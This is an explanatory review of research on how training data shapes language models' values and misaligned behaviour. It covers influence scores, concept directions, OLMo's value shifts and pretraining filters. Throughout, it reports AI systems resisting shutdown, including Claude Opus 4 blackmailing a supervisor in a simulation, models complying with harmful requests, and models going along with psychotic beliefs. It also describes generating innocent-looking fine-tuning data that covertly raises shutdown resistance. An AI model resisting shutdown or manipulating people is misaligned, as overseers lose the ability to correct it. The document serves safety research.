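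A plausible explanation is that absurd advice is stronger evidence about the adviser's character, because a well-meaning adviser might recommend the wrong course but only a malicious or careless one would recommend typewriting. Paulo and colleagues found only moderate support for something like this. Influence was correlated with how wrong and how overconfident the advice was, but selecting examples by these qualities changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence. They have no convincing account of what makes an example influential.

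### Different models, different examples

Paulo and colleagues repeated the work on ten models from the Qwen and Llama families. All of them became misaligned, and in each case retraining without the most influential fifth of the fine-tuning data produced a less misaligned model than retraining without the least influential fifth.

However, the models differed in which examples mattered most. For the advice about cars, most rank correlations between two models' scores were between 0.3 and 0.6. For careers and education, some were negative. Two training runs of the same model gave correlations between 0.75 and 0.85, so random variation explains only part of the differences between models.

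Retraining confirmed the differences between models' scores. When the researchers used another model's scores to choose which examples to remove from OLMo's data, OLMo's behaviour usually changed less than when they used OLMo's own scores. Scores from models in the same family were not consistently better substitutes. Selecting data for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 with scores from the 14-billion-parameter version produced only half the effect of using the smaller model's own scores.

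The agreement is still much higher than the near-zero correlation that Ruis and colleagues found between two models' pretraining scores. Models probably differ less when their fine-tuning examples all teach one behaviour.

### Tracing a concept instead of an answer

A query based on one answer can also retrieve documents that share its incidental words. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the answer with a direction in the model's internal activations that represents a trait such as evil or flattery. One way to find the direction is to average the model's activations over responses that show the trait, then subtract the average over responses that don't.

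Let **a** be the model's activations in one layer and **v** the direction. The strength of the concept is c(θ) = **v** · **a**, and a document's influence on it is:

−∇c(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The formula is the same as for an ordinary influence score, except that c has replaced the log-probability of the answer.

This takes as long as an ordinary influence function, so Kowal and colleagues derive cheaper versions. They first ignore curvature, and then ignore the way that the parameters connect the activations for the query with those for the training example. What remains is how far the training example pushes the activations along **v**. They estimate this with a method called projection difference:

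**v** · (**a** for the training answer − **a** for the model's own answer)

An even simpler method, the vector filter, leaves out the model's own answer, which saves time because the model doesn't have to write an answer to every training prompt. But it also gives high scores to examples the model has little to learn from. If a model already flatters its users, a flattering example will hardly change it, but the vector filter will still rank that example near the top.

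| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |

The twentyfold speedup therefore applies to the vector filter. The times for the two slow methods also exclude the time needed to compute the inverse Hessian.

### What concept scores can filter

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets, each half harmless and half containing bad opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, removed the examples each method scored highest or lowest, and retrained. A language model then rated the retrained models for evil on a scale from 0 to 100. On all four datasets, removing examples by their concept influence scores changed the rating more predictably than using scores from ordinary influence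 functions.

Averaging over a whole dataset can hide a large effect from some of its examples. Training on all of the insecure code gave an evil score of only about 1, but training on the most influential 10 to 20 percent gave about 10.

The low-compute methods did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice and opinions. They were less reliable for mathematical mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. In FAR.AI's summary of the work, the researchers recommend gradient methods when the training data differs greatly from the behaviour, and the low-compute methods when the two are similar. Many value-laden outputs seem to belong to the first case, because the texts behind them may be about quite different subjects.

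They also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features people can often interpret, to find what the influential examples had in common. For an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws, ordinary influence functions highlighted features for legal terms, tax relief and food, while concept influence highlighted features for slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The two methods' scores measure changes in different quantities, so it means little that one concept influence feature scored almost 2,000 times as high as the top feature from ordinary influence functions.

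On ordinary training data, the simplest method, the vector filter, did best. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a set of volunteer-written conversations. Training on the full dataset raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 percent of the data that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Matching that score with so much less data is useful, though the evil score was only about 1.5 points lower on a 100-point scale.

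Choosing a concept in advance can hide the cause of an answer. Someone who traces the shutdown reply with a direction for self-preservation will find texts that strengthen self-preservation. If the reply came from a habit of imitating characters in films, the search could miss that cause. Testing several concepts on the same data and comparing how well each predicts the effect of retraining would reduce this risk.

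### Where OLMo's values change

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) examines the ordinary post-training of OLMo 3 7B, whereas the work on bad advice starts from a dataset built to cause harm. The researchers used 43,960 requests in which a helpful answer has to favour one of two values, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health. A language model judged which value each answer favoured, and the researchers combined the judgments into a ranking of 265 values.

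The model was tested after pretraining and each later stage. Its values changed most during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example dialogues, and during direct preference optimization (DPO), when it learns to prefer one of two answers. Safety-related values rose in the ranking during supervised fine-tuning and fell again during DPO. Reinforcement learning changed the values little, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program could check.

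*Value Drifts* (2025), a study of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, found that supervised fine-tuning was the dominant influence on the values the models expressed. Supervised fine-tuning was also important in the OLMo results, but DPO had a larger role than in *Value Drifts*. According to an abstract published by MATS, a research training programme, most of OLMo's change during DPO came from the model becoming less likely to refuse requests. The apparent shift in many values may therefore be largely this one change.

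In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels also tried to predict the shifts before training. For each pair of answers in the DPO data, they subtracted the model's activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one. They measured how far this difference pointed towards each value and averaged the results over the dataset. The predicted and actual shifts had a rank correlation of 0.741.

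### Why 1 percent of a dataset can be enough

Using only 1 percent of the data gave similar predictions, because an average over a few thousand examples is already precise. Suppose a dataset has 300,000 pairs, and their pull towards some value averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. A random sample of 3,000 would estimate that average with a standard error of 0.018.

This would not work if the change depended on a few rare examples. If only 100 of the 300,000 pairs mattered, a 1 percent sample would contain one of them on average, and more than a third of samples would contain none. The researchers conclude that the values were spread throughout the datasets.

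Stability alone is weak evidence for this, because the average of a large sample is stable whether or not it measures the right thing. The argument also requires the predictions to be fairly accurate. It applies only to prediction, because the researchers did not show that training on 1 percent of the data changes the model as much as training on all of it.

Averages also miss some effects. In one preference dataset, the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones but much less safe than what OLMo would have written by itself. The method predicted that the model would become safer, but training made it less safe. The method also ranks the changes without predicting their size.

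In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models on one value at a time, using values from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, and measured how this affected 66 values. Comparing written descriptions of the values hardly predicted these effects, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing the activations that the values produced in the model predicted them better, with a correlation of 0.45 against an estimated ceiling of 0.89.

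The similarities between values were much the same in all the models, with an average correlation of 0.84. Values may therefore be related in similar ways across models even when, as in Paulo and colleagues' tests, the examples that influence them differ. If so, it would be safer to generalise about kinds of text than about particular documents.

### Every answer has a most influential example

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* also contains an objection to attribution itself. After DPO, OLMo began to go along with a user's psychotic beliefs. The researchers scored the training pairs with the activation method from *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. The highest-scoring pair favoured compliance over refusal, which seems to explain the behaviour, but the lowest-scoring pair favoured refusal, and the ranking does not explain why the model followed one and not the other.

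Some example always ranks first, so a top rank explains little. A model that had learned to refuse would also have a most influential example, probably a refusal. Someone who sees only the top of the list can construct a convincing explanation for either behavior.

A ranking puts some example first even if all the examples matter equally. The best way to test it is to retrain without the top-ranked examples and compare the result with retraining after random removal. If the examples mattered equally, removing the top fifth would have no more effect than removing any other fifth. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment it had more effect, so their ranking contains information about which examples matter.

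*Probe-Based Data Attribution* gives a stronger example from ordinary training data. After DPO, OLMo 2 7B sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers removed or reversed 30,000 of the 378,341 answer pairs in the DPO data and retrained the model.

| Change to 30,000 pairs | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 7.63% |
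| Removing random pairs | 6.67% |
| Removing the top-ranked pairs | 2.86% |
| Reversing the preference in random pairs | 4.96% |
| Reversing the preference in the top-ranked pairs | 1.66% |

In many of the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused. This pattern explains more than a single top-ranked example can, because it reveals a mistake in how the dataset was built and suggests a way to correct it. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for LESS, though each retraining cost extra.

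The OLMo values study partly explains why opposing examples don't prevent a change. Its researchers divided a set of user conversations into a safer and a less safe half. Training on the safer half alone made the model safer than training on both halves, despite using less data. The less safe conversations had therefore been pushing the model the other way, but the safer ones outweighed them. An account of a model's values needs to describe this balance as well as identify the top examples.

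The objection still largely applies to pretraining. Some passage had to rank as the top influence on the model's refusal to be shut down, and Grosse and colleagues did not retrain their model without HAL's farewell or the other texts they found. The better evidence is that several top passages share a theme and that their influence persists across languages. Neither follows merely from the fact that some passage must rank first.

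## Experiments that change what models read about AI

Removing a few passages from a pretraining corpus would have no measurable effect, but removing or adding a whole class of documents can. If researchers change the amount of pretraining text about dangerous or well-behaved AI and the model's choices in shutdown scenarios change too, they have good evidence, without computing influence scores, that such text affects those choices.

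Experiments that change what a model reads about AI can't identify which documents were responsible for its behavior. If a model resists shutdown less after its developers remove every text about AI, the earlier resistance could have come from ten novels or a million forum posts. An influence scan can identify a specific passage, such as HAL's farewell, but it doesn't show that the model would have answered differently without stories of that kind.

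Researchers can remove stories about hostile AI to test whether those stories contributed to a behaviour. If they instead add stories about kind AI, they test whether new text can change the behaviour, regardless of what caused it.

### The source of Claude's blackmail

The best-known claim about such a theme concerns a simulation in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor in up to 96 percent of runs to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, or whether it came from the pretrained model and post-training had failed to discourage it. They now believe the second explanation is largely right.

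Kutasov and colleagues' evidence includes a scaled-down post-training run on a smaller model, using mainly alignment data. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell only slightly and levelled off early. This is good evidence that the alignment data did little to discourage blackmail. It is weaker evidence that post-training didn't encourage blackmail, because the run left out most of the other training, such as learning to reach a goal using tools. The longer version of the post lists bad generalisation from that other training as a separate hypothesis. Kutasov and colleagues reject it partly because misalignment kept falling during reinforcement learning, but they tested this only on tasks aimed at harmlessness.

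They also changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI was not called Claude, though the rate was still quite high when it was. The difference fits their view that the model falls back on what it expects of AIs in general when it isn't playing the character that safety training shaped.

To test the role of those expectations, the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories in which an AI acts in line with Claude's constitution, and then on ordinary chat transcripts. Although the stories were not about blackmail or the other test scenarios, the model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without them. A larger dataset, which combined such stories with articles, podcast transcripts and other documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.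 The rate kept falling as they increased the dataset to about 350 million tokens, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

The measured result is that training on text about well-behaved AI makes blackmail less likely. Kutasov and colleagues go beyond this result in believing that the model's expectations of AI came from science fiction. Anthropic's announcement also goes beyond it, blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

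Training that reduces a behaviour doesn't show what caused it. In another experiment, the researchers trained Claude on 3 million tokens of conversations in which it advises users who face ethical dilemmas. Misaligned behaviour fell from 22 percent to about 1 percent, but this doesn't show that Claude had learned blackmail from examples of bad advice. The stories could likewise have suppressed a behaviour that came from somewhere else. Many thrillers feature an employee who is about to lose a job and discovers the boss's affair, and a model could continue that plot without having read any stories about evil AI.

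Comparing with a model trained without the stories doesn't establish whether the hero being an AI mattered, or how much any extra fiction would have helped. A better comparison would be a model trained on the same number of stories about admirable people. Kutasov and colleagues say they are still unsure what the stories need to contain.

Press reports of the claim differed. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) presented it as Anthropic's view. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) stated that the company "has traced" the behaviour to science fiction in the training corpus. Anthropic had not traced it in the sense of training-data attribution. Neither version of its post reports influence scores, a search of the corpus, or a model trained without science fiction.

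### Pretraining without text about AI

Tice and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, intending only the material about AI to differ. They pretrained the models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then trained them on 50 billion tokens of mostly longer and higher-quality text, a stage often called midtraining. They left the data unfiltered for one model. For another, they used a blocklist to remove general discussion of AI and unfavourable mentions of other non-human minds, including HAL 9000. They trained the other two on the unfiltered data plus about one percent of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

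The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation, such as designing one's own successor, and offers an aligned action and a misaligned one that would help an AI survive or gain power. For the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, they generated an average of about 2,800 aligned and 2,800 misaligned documents per question in which an AI faces a similar choice. They generated none for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks, so those questions test whether the effect spreads to new situations.

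| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model's row is the most relevant to where these choices come from. Ordinary web text about AI seems to have made the model choose misaligned actions more often, including on questions that no synthetic document covered. But the blocklist removed news reports and safety research along with science fiction, so the result doesn't show that stories about evil machines were the cause. A model that has read almost nothing about AI may also lack the information to infer that deceiving its developers would be useful, and Tice and colleagues think this was probably true of their filtered model.

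Adding documents about misaligned AI had a small effect on the questions they matched and none on the others. The unfiltered corpus already contained a great deal of such text, so another one percent may have taught the model little that was new. The result therefore does not rule out fiction about evil AI as a cause of misalignment. For a theme this common, removing documents is a better test of what the theme contributed than adding more.

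The main weakness is that the researchers could afford only one training run for each condition. Their error bars reflect variation across eight versions of each prompt, not variation between runs. A rise of 6 points could easily be chance, but a fall of more than 30 points on two sets of questions is much harder to dismiss. The questions also offer only two actions, so they measure which one a model prefers when answering a written question, not whether it would blackmail anyone.

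### What survives later training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They tested the models on the questions with matching documents, using a system prompt that told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on synthetic documents about aligned AI, so post-training didn't erase the effect of those documents.

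However, after post-training, the model that had read extra documents about misaligned AI was less misaligned than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to bad behaviour may make a model easier to train out of it. Such reversals are a serious problem for influence scans of pretrained models, because a story that makes a refusal more likely before post-training might make it less likely afterwards.

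In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how easily later training can override such documents. They invented a setting so that models could not already have learned about it from the web. In it, the model chooses which ship's crew to send on a trading run, and can either follow a charter of rules or pick the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and picking the cheapest crew led to the same choice.

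When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning but changed 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, to favour the cheapest crew over the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. It still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

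Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a Gemma 4 model that answered without reasoning first, the charter documents produced an uplift of 34 percent after ordinary fine-tuning but only 8 percent after reinforcement learning. When the researchers let the model reason, it sometimes quoted charter phrases it had seen only in those documents, then picked the cheapest crew anyway. A text search would link such an answer to the charter documents, even though the model's choice went against them.

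This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that its improvements lasted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's training rewarded harmless behaviour, which its documents also encouraged. In the shipping experiments, later training either didn't specify the motive or worked against it. Documents about AI seem to affect a finished assistant most when post-training supports them, or at least doesn't conflict with them.

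The experiments also show that describing a principle is often not enough. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples. The charter documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with those two rules from 19 to 53 percent, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 26 to 37 percent. The gains were smaller when the researchers replaced documents that demonstrated the two rules with documents that only described them. A story in which a machine refuses to be shut down could likewise have more effect than an essay explaining why a machine might refuse, but nobody has tested this.

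### Training data that avoids the subject of shutdown

All these experiments change documents that are openly about the behaviour or character in question. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) instead searched for fine-tuning data that changes a model's behaviour but appears unrelated to that behaviour. They targeted eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown.

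To produce their printed example, the researchers had one language model write a short description of a dataset and another write about 150 matching examples. They fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-1.7B on the examples and measured how often it showed the target behaviour. Language models also judged whether the data looked ordinary and whether its effect would be hard to guess. The program kept the best-scoring descriptions, made small changes to them and repeated the process.

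For shutdown, the researchers listed 32 forbidden words and phrases, including "pull the plug", "self-preservation" and "survive". This method only instructs the models that write the data to avoid them, while the other three methods filter text against the list.

The printed examples include a dinner menu for six, an explanation of a machine-learning technique and advice on avoiding crowds in Japan. After training on this dataset, the model was told that a startup was closing and would delete everything, including the model itself. It responded, "Is there anything I can do to prevent this?" But the effect was weak. Only 6 of the model's 80 answers to questions about shutdown showed any resistance.

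These results may also have a more mundane explanation. Ye and colleagues retested a sample of datasets from a larger collection covering 18 behaviours. Of these datasets, 71 percent increased resistance to shutdown, whatever behaviour they were meant to produce. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning on their datasets makes the model more likely to engage with questions about shutdown, where it would otherwise often give a disclaimer or a stock refusal. If so, the menus and travel tips may have made the model more likely to discuss shutdown without teaching it to value its own existence.

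Either way, an attribution search for words about shutdown or stories about machines would miss nearly all of this data. The keyword filter in Grosse and colleagues' study would probably have discarded the dinner menu before the influence calculation. People can't reliably predict the effect either. When machine-learning researchers read samples from 64 datasets and guessed which behaviour each would produce, they were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

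Readers who already know what a model said can also easily find a matching theme in its training data. One of the printed training examples is a ghost story in which something seems to be erasing a lighthouse keeper "from the world", and someone who knew that the model had resisted deletion might take this for the source. Two of the three printed answers about shutdown also open with "Okay, understood", exactly like a training reply to a user who had decided to keep a messy closet. The model probably picked up the phrase there, but the match hardly explains the resistance.

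The study shows that developers can't assume data is irrelevant to shutdown just because it never mentions the subject. It doesn't show that travel tips affect a model's attitude to shutdown when they are part of a pretraining corpus, because these datasets are tiny and the model saw nothing else during fine-tuning. Texts with no visible connection to AI may also be behind some of the misaligned choices in the blocklist experiment, where Tice and colleagues' filtered model still chose the misaligned action on 22 percent of the textbook questions.

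### Do highly ranked themes change behaviour?

Text about AI seems to influence value-laden outputs. Four of the top ten passages in Grosse and colleagues' unfiltered scan for the shutdown reply involved an artificial mind. When Tice and colleagues removed text about AI from a different model's corpus, misaligned choices fell by 14 to 18 points. These findings support each other only loosely, because the first concerns a written refusal and the second a choice between two prepared actions.

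Nobody has run a similar test for the scan's other main theme, the human wish to survive. Tice and colleagues' blocklist would have left the story of the man dying of thirst in the corpus. Researchers could also filter out stories of human survival, but these are harder to recognise by keyword and probably teach a model much else about people.

A class of documents could also greatly reduce a behaviour without any single document ranking high in a scan. The documents about aligned AI lowered misaligned choices on the textbook questions from 40 to 6 percent. If every question had started and ended at those rates, the log-odds of the misaligned choice (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of the aligned choice) would have fallen by about 2.3 nats. The researchers added roughly 7.5 million such documents, so the average effect would be about 0.0000003 nats per document. That is far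 below the scores of around 0.1 for the top passages in Grosse and colleagues' scans of their largest model.

Many of the documents were probably redundant, but that average treats their effects as additive. When Tice and colleagues added synthetic text throughout pretraining, the model chose the misaligned action 13.2 percent of the time after post-training. When they added only about a tenth as much, at the very end of base-model training, the figure was 15.2 percent. Most of the 7.5 million documents may have contributed very little once the model had trained on the others.

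These documents would also have negative scores for a misaligned answer. The passages that Grosse and colleagues print for the shutdown reply all have positive scores. A list of only positively scored passages can suggest what encouraged a refusal, but it omits the kind of text that had by far the largest effect in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

Tice and colleagues have released the models and data needed to compare influence scores with the effect of filtering, but they leave data attribution to future work. Someone could compute influence scores on the unfiltered model for its answers to the textbook questions, then add up the scores of every document the blocklist removed. If this total predicted the filtered model's lower rate better than the total for an equally large random set of documents did, that would be a good reason to trust influence scores for themes. A total near zero would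 suggest that scans can miss a theme the model learned early and thoroughly, even when removing that theme from the training data changes the model's choices.
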